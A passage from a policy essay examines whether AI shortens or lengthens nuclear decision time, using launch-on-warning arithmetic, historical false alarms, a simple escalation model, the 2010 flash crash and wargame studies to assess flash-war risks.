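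Horowitz also doubts that a fast conventional defeat would necessarily push a government into reckless nuclear decisions. Nuclear war plans often start with a conventional war going badly, so planners already allow for stress and short deadlines. He concedes that this is less reassuring when conventional and nuclear command systems are entangled.

A government that wants reliable weapons may still not get them. Armed forces around the world, for example, use information systems with well-known cyber vulnerabilities. Horowitz answers that such a system may work well until somebody hacks it, whereas an algorithm can also fail because of poor training data or use in the wrong situation, so commanders have more reason to be cautious. But they have to discover the fault first, and a warning program that fails only in a real nuclear crisis could run for years without any sign of trouble.

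Commanders may not know which of their systems use AI. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan points out that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 nuclear command systems, and that a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors feed into them or could. A general could keep AI away from the launch order without knowing which programs had shaped the report he was reading. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), the association, which campaigns for arms control, also describes nuclear-armed states as rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear operations. That is hard to reconcile with the view that armed forces are cautious about AI, although much depends on whether the AI is scheduling maintenance or interpreting an attack.

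Leaders may also sometimes want to limit their own ability to back down, so that their threats are more believable. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation has this effect by surveying over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that humans controlled the launch, and others that a machine would launch automatically if it detected an intervention. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. It made the politicians nine points more likely to support backing down, though on average they did not find the automated threat more believable.

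Survey respondents were told that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince a sceptical enemy that it did. Even so, the survey weakens the claim that leaders will always prefer flexibility. Horowitz contributed to both the claim and this evidence against it. A secure government has little reason to gamble in this way, but a government has more reason if it is losing a war or fears that an enemy will kill its leaders before they can respond. Good engineering cannot remove that temptation, so stability here depends on governments showing restraint.

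### Physical limits on speed

Computers can exchange data in milliseconds, but missiles, ships and aircraft still have to travel. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 3 km in ten seconds and 300 km in about 17 minutes. At 300 km, a government usually loses little by letting people examine what a program recommends.

Exchanges at machine speed are most plausible where attacks arrive almost instantly, as with cyberattacks, jamming, lasers and drones operating very close to each other. Altmann and Sauer's two swarms would have a fraction of a second to react because they had been deployed side by side. Governments can gain time by keeping such forces further apart, although this is difficult in a narrow strait or along a disputed border.

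A fast exchange of this kind can still affect decisions about slower weapons. An automated cyber defence might strike back at a network that also carried the other side's nuclear warnings, and the other side could misread this as easily as an attack on its early-warning satellites. Its leaders might have half an hour before any missile landed, but they would be making decisions based on a false belief. CSIS therefore warns that states attacking an opponent's algorithms must avoid blinding the opponent.

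Distance also protects nuclear forces that AI has found. Horowitz points out that an attacker who locates a mobile missile launcher must still send its position to a weapon, which must arrive before the launcher moves. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h takes about 40 minutes to cover 600 km. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could travel up to 27 km, leaving a circle of over 2,200 square kilometres to search. A missile that arrived in six minutes would reduce that area to about 50 square kilometres. Continuous tracking could guide the weapon to the moving launcher, but a drone or satellite would have to keep the launcher in view while its crew tried to hide it.

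To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy nearly every launcher at about the same time. Suppose there are 50, and each attack succeeds independently 90% of the time. On average, five launchers would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 200. Even with a 99% success rate, there would be a 40% chance that at least one survived. The attacks might not succeed or fail independently, since a breakthrough in tracking could expose every launcher at once, but a fault in that tracking system could also save them all.

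The war in Iran offers a partial test. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that, after five weeks of American and Israeli attacks on more than 12,000 targets, US intelligence estimated that roughly half of Iran's missile launchers were intact. Their sources credited mainly tunnels, but also Iran's success in firing from mobile launchers and then moving them. The Pentagon called the report "completely wrong". Israeli officials put the share of working launchers at 20–25%, excluding those that bombing had buried or cut off. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reported that by May Iran still fielded about 70% of its mobile launchers and had regained access to most of its underground sites.

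If the estimates are roughly right, AI-assisted targeting and control of the air did not come close to eliminating a mobile missile force. But the United States was short of bunker-busting bombs and often tried to seal tunnel entrances instead of destroying what was inside. An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons would not face the same limit. Iran's experience is therefore better evidence of how hard launchers are to destroy with conventional weapons than of whether they would survive a nuclear first strike.

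Submarines are even harder to track. Radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so an underwater drone following a submarine has trouble reporting the submarine's position. The drone also has to be quiet, stay at sea for a long time and run on the little power it can carry. British and Chinese missile submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, where an enemy could place sensors in advance. But Horowitz thinks deploying enough sensors would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. He accepts that the danger would grow if these technologies improved faster than most experts assume.

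A government that knows an enemy is hunting its launchers may be frightened even if the hunt is failing, because it cannot tell how well the enemy's tracking works. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue in a 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI could encourage riskier nuclear postures even without undermining deterrence. The physical obstacles make a successful first strike unlikely, but they steady a crisis only if the potential victim also believes a strike would probably fail. Governments could help by not boasting about their ability to find mobile missiles.

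### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

Losing a drone endangers no pilot. This could be an advantage in a crisis that neither side wants to escalate, though Sacks and RAND treat it as a weakness in deterrence. A dead or captured pilot creates public pressure to retaliate, while a government can write off a drone as lost equipment. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a strike, then called it off, saying it would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

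One case cannot show how much the absence of a pilot mattered, since Trump may have had other reasons to avoid a war. Drones may also make incidents more common, because governments will send them where they would not risk a pilot, and opponents will be more willing to shoot at them. If losing a drone is half as likely to provoke retaliation as losing a crewed aircraft, but happens three times as often, the expected number of retaliations rises by half.

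The advantage also disappears when a drone kills people on the other side, or when it was doing a job its owner badly needs in a crisis, such as watching for missile launches. Uncrewed patrols are most likely to calm a confrontation if governments use them to replace crewed patrols and do not fly closer to the enemy just because no pilot is aboard.

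## Does AI shorten or lengthen the time leaders have to decide?

Pessimists expect AI to give leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and optimists expect it to give them more. Both could be right, because a crisis between nuclear powers has a slow part and a fast part. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* separates the days in which governments discover a crisis and negotiate from the minutes in which they must respond to a missile launch. Better warning software could give leaders more minutes to respond to a launch, even while faster conventional war leaves them fewer days to negotiate.

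### The arithmetic of warning time

For a government that plans to launch on warning, the time its leaders have is the result of a subtraction:

*decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + conference + transmission)*

Detection lasts until a sensor registers the launch. During assessment, crews judge whether the signal is real. The conference step covers reaching the leader and advisers and explaining the options. Transmission covers sending the order and firing the missiles.

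Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer, sets out a timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* for a Russian attack on the United States with intercontinental missiles. He expects a satellite to detect the hot exhaust one minute after launch. By minute 4, warning crews must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. If confidence is medium or high, staff contact the president and whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, finishes explaining the options by minute 10, and the president can deliberate until minute 17. Confirming the president's identity, sending the order and checking it at the launch sites take until minute 22. The US missiles then leave their silos over five minutes, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. If the first warheads land at minute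 27, the other steps take 20 minutes and leave the president seven to decide.

Other estimates are similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who put the president's time at less than 10 minutes, including time to absorb the information. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three minutes at best. An article in the Nepali magazine Himal gives a minute and a half for Cold War sensors to report a launch and another two and a half for crews to interpret the data, which adds up to Blair's four minutes. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a 1975 RAND report in which US missiles reached high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, which is reasonably consistent with Blair's five minutes from decision to first launch.

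Shorter missile flights leave leaders much less time to decide. Lewis, in *Night of Murder*, gives a flight time of about ten minutes for a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory towards the United States. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated that a missile from the Pakistani air base at Sargodha would reach New Delhi, 581 km away, in about eight minutes, and could take as little as five on a low trajectory. That distance is about 7% of the range of a typical American or Soviet intercontinental missile. Flight time rises roughly with the square root of distance, so the eight-minute flight takes about a quarter as long as an intercontinental one.

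The table subtracts the time for Blair's American steps from each flight time. India and Pakistan have their own procedures, so the last two rows are only illustrative.

| Attack | Flight time (minutes) | Left after detection and assessment (4) | Left after conference (6) | Left after transmission and launch (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, Russia to US | 27 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
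| Submarine missile, low trajectory, to US | 10 | 6 | 0 | −10 |
| Sargodha to New Delhi, ordinary trajectory | 8 | 4 | −2 | −12 |
| Sargodha to New Delhi, low trajectory | 5 | 1 | −5 | −15 |

A negative number means that the silo-based missiles cannot get away in time, however quickly the leader decides. Mian and colleagues similarly conclude that crews in South Asia would at best have time to confirm that the signal was real, and that any response before impact would have to be automatic. Lewis thinks it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile arrived.

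The ten-minute submarine attack is an extreme case. Gronlund and Wright found in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (1992) that such flights could be about as short as the time needed to launch intercontinental missiles. But in *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), the CIA expected Soviet submarines to use ordinary trajectories even if a few moved closer to the American coast. Stealthy cruise missiles could give even less warning. Blair thinks they would probably reach their targets undetected.

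The US can still retaliate after missing the deadline, which applies only to its silo-based missiles. In Blair's timeline, US submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have landed. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, stress that a president can take as long as he or she likes and that launching is not the default. They recommend making nuclear forces and their communications more survivable, so that a president loses less by waiting, but they advise against giving up the option to launch quickly.

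### What software can speed up

AI can save little time in detecting a missile launch. Early-warning satellites already report launches within about a minute, and software cannot detect a missile's exhaust before its engine ignites.

Assessment is more promising. The Pentagon's planned Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, which is supposed to display new data within five seconds, would do some of this work. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that current tools struggle to distinguish objects flying close together and to keep their models of enemy missiles up to date. The new software is meant to attach a confidence score to each alert, much as the warning crews Blair describes must do by minute 4. If a program could make that judgment reliably in five seconds, the president would gain almost three minutes, an increase of about 40%.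 This is an upper limit, because the Pentagon wants the tool for space and missile threats in general, and displaying an alert in five seconds is much easier than assessing it correctly.

Part of the assessment also has to wait until radar can detect the missiles. Chambers and colleagues explain that US procedure requires confirmation from two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. In Blair's timeline, the missiles come into view of ground radars only between minutes 10 and 15. A president who waits for the radar data therefore has two to seven minutes left to decide, even if software interpreted the satellite data instantly.

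The conference depends on people, and Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real alerts. Software could summarise the attack more clearly, and Chambers and colleagues describe an Air Force project to give the president a visual display, like the models officials use during hurricanes. But somebody still has to find the president, who still has to understand a choice that he or she may have rehearsed only once or twice. Training the advisers and preparing a crisis handbook, which the study also recommends, might save as much time as better software.

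The automated parts of transmission are already fast. The launch order is about half the length of a tweet. Human checks and firing the missiles in sequence take up most of the ten minutes. Replacing the launch crews might save two minutes, but would remove the last people who could notice a mistake. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command accidentally retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

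AI can therefore add the most time where leaders already have the most. In the submarine case, leaders would have 10 − (1 + 10) = −1 minute even with an instant assessment and no conference. In South Asia, faster warning might do harm by making launch on warning look feasible. India cannot adopt such a policy for now because it stores its warheads apart from their launchers. Mian and colleagues expect that if India or Pakistan did adopt one, false alarms would create a significant likelihood of accidental nuclear war.

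Missile defence creates similar pressure to automate. Scientific American's 2008 article *Perilous Pursuit* reports that India's imported radar could detect a missile and work out its course within 110 seconds of launch. Indian developers claimed that their planned interceptors would destroy the missile three minutes after detection. The whole process would take 290 seconds, and the missile's flight might last perhaps 300, so an officer who took 15 seconds to approve the interception could be too late. Firing an interceptor is far less drastic than firing a nuclear missile, but Pakistan might still mistake the launch for an attack.

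### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

According to Scientific American, American warning systems produced an average of 2,600 false alarms of Soviet missile launches a year, or about seven a day, between 1977 and 1988. Geese and turbulent air can trigger false alarms on radar, and reflected sunlight can trigger them on infrared satellites. Very few of these alarms escalated. The best-known exceptions had different causes, which affects whether AI would have helped.

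On 9 November 1979, screens in American command centres showed a large Soviet attack. Chambers and colleagues attribute this to someone mistakenly loading a test scenario into the live warning system. Crews checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had registered no launch. On Blair's timeline for a real attack by intercontinental missiles, the crews would have until minute 4 to report their confidence in the warning, and the president would have seven minutes to choose a response.

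On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false attack warning. The number of missiles on the screens kept jumping for no apparent reason, and again the sensors had detected nothing. Some of the false missiles appeared to come from submarines, so the crews had to allow for a much shorter flight than in 1979. Scientific American reports that US staff once needed eight minutes to establish that a warning was false. A missile that takes half an hour to arrive leaves time for such a check, but eight minutes is as long as the entire ordinary flight from Sargodha to New Delhi.

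On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite indicated that five American intercontinental missiles were on their way. They would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had only the first few minutes to report. According to *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, the alarm had passed the prescribed checks, and regulations required Petrov to forward it. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Soviet radars never picked up any missiles. The satellite system had misclassified sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket exhaust.

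Chambers and colleagues conclude that staff recognised all past false warnings before a president had to decide whether to launch. They think the United States is extremely unlikely to launch a massive strike when there is no real threat, and worry more about misjudging an opponent during a war. Russia came closer to such a decision in January 1995, when its radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who held an emergency telephone conference with nuclear commanders. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance.

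### Would a trained classifier have done better?

A classifier trained on simulated attacks could have mistaken the 1979 false alarm for a real attack, because the data it would have received were a simulated attack. The more realistic the test scenario, the more confident the classifier would have been. The system needed a check on where its data came from, which does not require machine learning.

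Agahi describes using AI to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest faulty equipment. Such a program might have detected the fault in 1980, when missile counts jumped from moment to moment, an obvious example of an unusual pattern. But the sensors were working properly, so the program would have had to monitor the equipment between the sensors and the screens.

The 1983 case is harder to judge. Agahi suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and many recorded test launches are available. A classifier also trained on many examples of reflected sunlight might have distinguished sunlight from a launch. But the Soviet satellites were fairly new, and their designers had not prepared them for that particular alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. Simulated training data from the same designers would probably have left it out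 too.

Petrov's reason for doubt also came from outside the satellite data. Developers could program a system to treat small attacks as unlikely, but it might then classify a real attempt to kill the country's leaders with a few missiles as a false alarm, a mistake Petrov could also have made.

Software would have been most likely to help in 1995, when a program that compared radar tracks with a list of announced launches could have found the Norwegian notice in seconds. Matching tracks to launches is less impressive than judging an enemy's intentions, but it gives leaders time without requiring them to trust a conclusion they cannot check.

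Northrop Grumman's software is meant to reduce ordinary false alarms, such as geese tracked as missiles. Agahi explains that it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is likely to be a missile. Filtering out the false tracks would free crews to concentrate on the few alarms that might be real.

It would be hard to show that such a filter was safe enough to act without people. The American alarms from 1977 to 1988 total about 31,000. If a new classifier that had never seen these cases dismissed every one correctly, testers could be 95% confident that it would mistake fewer than about one false alarm in 10,000 for an attack, assuming that future alarms resembled the old ones. At 2,600 alarms a year, an error rate of one in 10,000 would still mean a false attack warning about every four years. The test also would not measure how often the classifier would miss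 a real attack.

Crews would have to catch the program's remaining mistakes, but bidt warns that they would hardly have time to check it and could only believe it. That is too pessimistic if the program's speed leaves them the three minutes they now spend on assessment, which is enough time to call a radar station. Horowitz suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that crews might even benefit from trusting an effective program slightly less than it deserves.

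### How conventional war uses up time

The war in Iran shows how fast conventional targeting has become. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, or one every 86 seconds, and averaged about one every four minutes over 38 days. CSIS's estimate of a tenfold increase since Maven is the clearest published measure of the change, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the totals also depend on how many aircraft and missiles were within reach. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, cautions that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

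AI has sped up finding targets more than it has sped up understanding what a strike would mean. Paul Damchik, a senior adviser on Army intelligence whom Mitchell quotes, said that AI had "really earned its place" in recognising targets, which used to take analysts far longer. But he said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today." Software may find a radar in seconds while analysts still need hours to work out whether the enemy also uses it to warn of nuclear attack.

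Suppose that 1% of targets might be connected to an opponent's nuclear forces, and that senior officials need three hours to discuss each one. At 340 targets a day, they would need about ten hours of discussion a day. At 1,000, they would need 30 hours, more than there are in a day. They would have to slow the campaign, discuss each target for less time or stop discussing some of them. The 1% and the three hours are invented, and Iran had no nuclear forces, but leaders in a war between nuclear powers at that pace would face this kind of choice.

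SIPRI argues that AI can speed up nuclear decisions even if no nuclear system uses it. Decision-support software pushes commanders and politicians to react faster, and they may carry the same expectation of speed into a nuclear crisis. The effect should be greatest in countries that can launch within minutes, whereas storing warheads separately from their delivery systems adds a delay that software can't remove. National rules for authorising a launch also affect how long a decision takes. SIPRI notes that the American, French and Russian leaders can decide alone, while China may require a group to agree, which probably takes longer and gives someone a chance to object.

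The two kinds of work also share people and equipment. General Gregory Guillot commands both NORAD, which assesses missile warnings, and US Northern Command, which has been moving to the Maven system, as Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* reports. This gives officers a common source of information for fast conventional operations and for judging a possible attack, though it does not mean that Maven controls nuclear warning. Chambers and colleagues add that a conventional war could damage or destroy warning sensors. Assessment would then take longer when leaders had the least time.

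SIPRI's argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect on a real nuclear decision. The evidence from South Asia concerns the slower part of a crisis. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* notes that observers tracked and reported Indian aircraft in real time during the 2019 Balakot confrontation, which sped up Pakistan's response. Lewis recounts that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, later said he had been ready to attack with missiles if Pakistan did not return a captured pilot. Pakistan released the pilot and the crisis ebbed. Governments need time to arrange such a way out, and missile-warning software cannot provide that time once the missiles are in the air.

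### Who gets the time that software saves

A minute saved in assessment gives the president another minute to decide if the flight time, the other steps and the deadline for issuing the order all stay the same. An opponent can shorten the flight time by moving submarines closer, or delay detection with weapons that are harder to see. Chambers and colleagues expected advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons to do this. Suppose, in Blair's example, that software cut assessment from three minutes to zero, but a new missile stayed hidden until minute 6. The president would have 27 − (6 + 0 + 6 + 10) = 5 minutes, two fewer than before. Without the software the president would have only two minutes, so it would still be worth buying, even though nobody would have more time than before.

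A government can also waste the time AI saves through its own actions. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that software can speed up warning much more easily than understanding. When China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could see ships and aircraft moving but could not be sure whether Beijing was sending a political message or preparing for war. Leaders need less certainty to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion, so a faster warning may lead them to raise readiness before they know what the warning means.

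The opponent can see some of those precautions. Himal describes Cold War procedures in which fighters took off, bomber crews prepared to start their engines and missile crews got ready before anyone asked the president for a decision. If software let these preparations begin three minutes sooner, the opponent might also become alarmed three minutes sooner. RSIS recommends asking whether a response is visible, whether it is reversible, and whether it creates commitments or closes off options. By that test, a government could use the extra minutes to alert its staff and check another sensor without moving its bombers.

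AI may give leaders the most extra time by detecting preparations for an attack before any launch. General Glen VanHerck, a former head of NORAD, wanted to combine data so that leaders could spot these preparations early and, as GovCIO Media quotes him, "pick up the phone" before a bomber or submarine fired anything. Chambers and colleagues found that the US government watches for such preparations less closely than it did during the Cold War, so there is room for improvement. A day's notice would help leaders far more than assessing an attack three minutes faster. But VanHerck also spoke of moving troops, and a rival might take those movements for preparations to attack. Leaders who learn a day early that an attack looks likely could also use that day to strike first. They are more likely to make a phone call instead if they trust their own forces to survive an attack.

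## Can automated forces escalate against each other without anyone intending it?

In a flash war, automated forces would react to each other and escalate before people could intervene. Leaders might not learn of the first shot until many more had been fired, whereas a president with seven minutes to answer a missile warning still makes the decision. Writing in Foreign Policy, Scharre compared the danger to flash crashes, in which trading programs send share prices tumbling within minutes. A flash war could happen even if nobody wanted it and every machine worked as programmed, but only if each side's responses kept getting stronger and came too fast for anyone to stop.

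### A small model

In a simple model, two forces take turns, and each move is measured by one number, such as missiles fired. Force A answers each move with one *a* times as large, and force B answers with one *b* times as large. If A opens with a move of size 1, B replies with *b*, A replies with *ab*, and B replies with *ab*². Each force's move is *ab* times its previous one, so the exchange grows if *ab* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

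With *a* = *b* = 1.2, each side hits back 20% harder than the last blow, so the twentieth reply is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as strong as the first act. Reaching that point takes twenty seconds if each reply takes a second. If each reply takes an hour because officers have to meet and ask for permission, it takes twenty hours, which gives either government most of a day to phone the other.

| A's replies (*a*) | B's replies (*b*) | *a* × *b* | Size after 20 replies, from a first move of 1 |
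|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 38 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.6, B's restraint ends the exchange even though A always hits back 1.5 times as hard as it was hit. A country can therefore partly protect itself by programming its own forces cautiously, even without its rival's agreement. But its commanders may resist this if they expect the first minutes to decide the battle.

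Speed matters, even though it does not appear in *a* × *b*, because it determines how far the exchange has gone before someone can change *a* or *b*. Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to understand what is happening and order a halt. If *a* = *b* = 1.2, the exchange will have grown to about 237 times its original size with one reply a second, but only 1.7 times with one reply every ten seconds. If *a* = *b* = 0.9, speed does no harm, because thirty fast replies shrink the exchange to 4% of its original size.

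The model leaves out a great deal, including the fact that real forces run out of weapons. If two drone patrols carry ten missiles each and replies grow by 20%, the patrol that fired first will run out at the eighth reply, unless the fight has drawn in other forces by then. The model also keeps *a* and *b* fixed, whereas leaders may become more cautious as the stakes rise, or angrier once people have died.

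Its worst simplification is probably its use of a single number to represent escalation. According to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, the strategist Richard Smoke held that an act of any size escalates a conflict when it breaks a limit that both sides recognise. One missile aimed at a command bunker may therefore matter more than 38 aimed at empty drones. Replies can also switch to a different kind of weapon. After President Trump called off his strike on Iran in 2019, the United States carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries, and it is hard to say whether that was more or less serious than the loss of a drone. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, reports that Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official now at GovAI, uses the term "wormhole escalation" for conflicts that no longer climb step by step.

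### How replies could grow without anyone choosing it

Two automated forces could hit back harder each time, which no sensible government would order, if their software overestimates the enemy's attacks. Suppose both forces have orders to respond in kind, but each side's software overestimates incoming attacks by 20%, perhaps because it counts some decoys as missiles. Each side would try to match the other's attack but reply with 20% more force, so the exchange would grow with every round. Each could inspect its own records and honestly conclude that the other had escalated.

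A badly chosen goal can have the same effect. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* assumes that military AI will aim to maximise the chance of winning, and compares the result to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. Software that ranks options by the chance of winning the next engagement might recommend a heavier strike each time, even though the leaders on both sides would prefer to avoid war.

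Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar whom Keating interviewed, gives an example of software simply optimizing for efficiency. The United States tries to destroy a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. A battle-management program reassigns the same target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. China's time to judge whether the attack is nuclear could then fall from minutes to seconds. A Chinese officer might see a large escalation in what an American planner considered a routine substitution.

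Developers could guard against some of this by limiting the size of any automatic reply, or by programming drones to retreat when fired at. People also tend to respond mildly to the loss of a machine. In wargames and surveys by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, described in The Forge, military participants retaliated less aggressively for a lost drone than for a crewed aircraft lost in similar circumstances. That is encouraging as long as officers choose the reply. An automated force would apply a rule written before the crisis, and it would treat the loss of a drone differently from the loss of a crewed aircraft only if the rule included that distinction.

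### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The usual example of programs producing a result nobody intended comes from finance. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructs how share prices collapsed and recovered in one afternoon. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

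- By 2:30 p.m., worries about European debt had already unsettled the market. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.
- At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and took no account of price or time.
- High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, probably bought the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000 in all. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
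- In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely by passing them back and forth, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%.
- At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

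The fund's program was dangerous because it treated high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers. Much of that volume came from computers trading the same contracts among themselves, partly in response to the fund's own sales. An air-defence program could make a similar mistake if it measured the threat by how many enemy radars were on, when the enemy had switched them on in response to drones from the program's own side.

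Press reports widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The firm said it had not meant to disrupt the market, but its choice of program was careless. In an earlier sale, it had used a mixture of manual trading and programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

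A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had paused automatically after the sudden fall so that people could check what was happening. Some suspected faulty data, others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard of, and a significant number withdrew from the market. Some shares were left with almost no real buyers or sellers, and trades went through at a cent or at $100,000. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from the share's price at 2:40.

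Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the E-Mini trades in sequence and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Their computers compete to trade just before a price changes. On a calm day this speeds up price changes slightly without pushing the market in one direction. During the crash, when there were many sellers and few buyers, the same behaviour deepened the fall. A weapon might likewise complete years of peacetime patrols without trouble and still behave dangerously in a crisis.

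People who warn of flash war sometimes make the 2010 flash crash sound simpler or larger than it was. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law writes that the Dow Jones index fell by over 9% in five minutes and that high-frequency programs were the main drivers. SEC and CFTC staff found that the major indices had lost over 4% before they dropped another 5–6% within minutes, and they traced the start of the crash to one large seller in a nervous market.

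### How well the comparison fits war

Altmann and Sauer are right that no higher authority can halt two hostile forces, and the crash also shows why it matters who pauses. The Chicago exchange's five-second halt applied to every trader at once and gave buyers time to return, whereas the separate pauses by individual firms took buyers out of the market while others kept selling. A country that paused its own weapons would be like one of those firms, because its enemy could keep firing. In the model, a pause by one side sets *a* to zero and ends the exchange. In a real clash, it would end the exchange only if the enemy's weapons were firing solely in response to attacks. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law therefore suggests circuit breakers for weapons on both sides, which would require a treaty between the rivals.

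Falling share prices also attract bargain hunters, because the companies are still worth roughly what they were an hour before. Their buying can slow the fall. A weakened fleet has no such protection and may look easier to attack. The closest equivalent in a crisis is that both governments want to avoid a war, but they need time to act on that.

The exchanges could cancel the worst trades after the market closed, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Regulators had detailed trading records and still needed almost five months to publish their explanation of that afternoon. After a clash at sea, each government would have only its own records and perhaps a few hours to decide whether the other side had attacked on purpose.

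Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. The trading programs could buy and sell without human approval, but a force whose weapons wait for a human order cannot take part in a flash war, however quickly its sensors work. Most weapons also take time to reach their targets, so a flash war is unlikely to erupt faster than a market crash except at very close range or in cyber and electronic attacks. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law expects that it could, because a battlefield is less predictable than a market.

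On the other hand, trading firms' programs interacted every working day under common rules, and the crash still surprised the firms. The autonomous weapons of two rival navies might not meet until a crisis, and each navy would keep its software secret. The crash is good evidence that programs with separate, reasonable aims can produce bad results together, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that would happen between armed forces.

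### What the wargames tested

No flash war has happened yet, so researchers use wargames, in which people play the leaders or commanders in an imagined conflict. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* reports that in its game "the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation". The players used autonomy settings to signal resolve, and this result suggests that doing so is risky.

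Switching weapons to a more automated setting sends a political message, but it can also let a machine fire sooner. For example, a team might switch its ships' defences to automatic to show that it will not back down. If the other team sends a drone closer to test the threat, the ships could destroy it before anyone on the first team can decide that it was only a probe. The first team would then have started a shooting incident when it meant only to give a warning. A human crew could have held fire, though it might also have shot the drone down.

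RAND recommended wargaming more scenarios. A single game cannot separate the effect of speed from the effects of the scenario, the rules and the players. To isolate the effect of speed, organisers would have to run the same crisis many times, with slower weapons in some of the games. An article on nuclear wargaming in War on the Rocks points out that a game played only once or twice is still useful for learning how players reach their decisions. It can also change minds. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, an American game of 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game contributed to a shift in US policy away from the belief that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Neither RAND's game nor Proud Prophet measured how likely its outcome was.

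CSIS designed its 2023 games as an experiment. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, made decisions for a fictional country called Green. Green's ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with Purple, and both Green and Purple had second-strike forces. The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same information, except that only one group knew how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The players were not told that Purple's moves followed a script that escalated in each of the three rounds.

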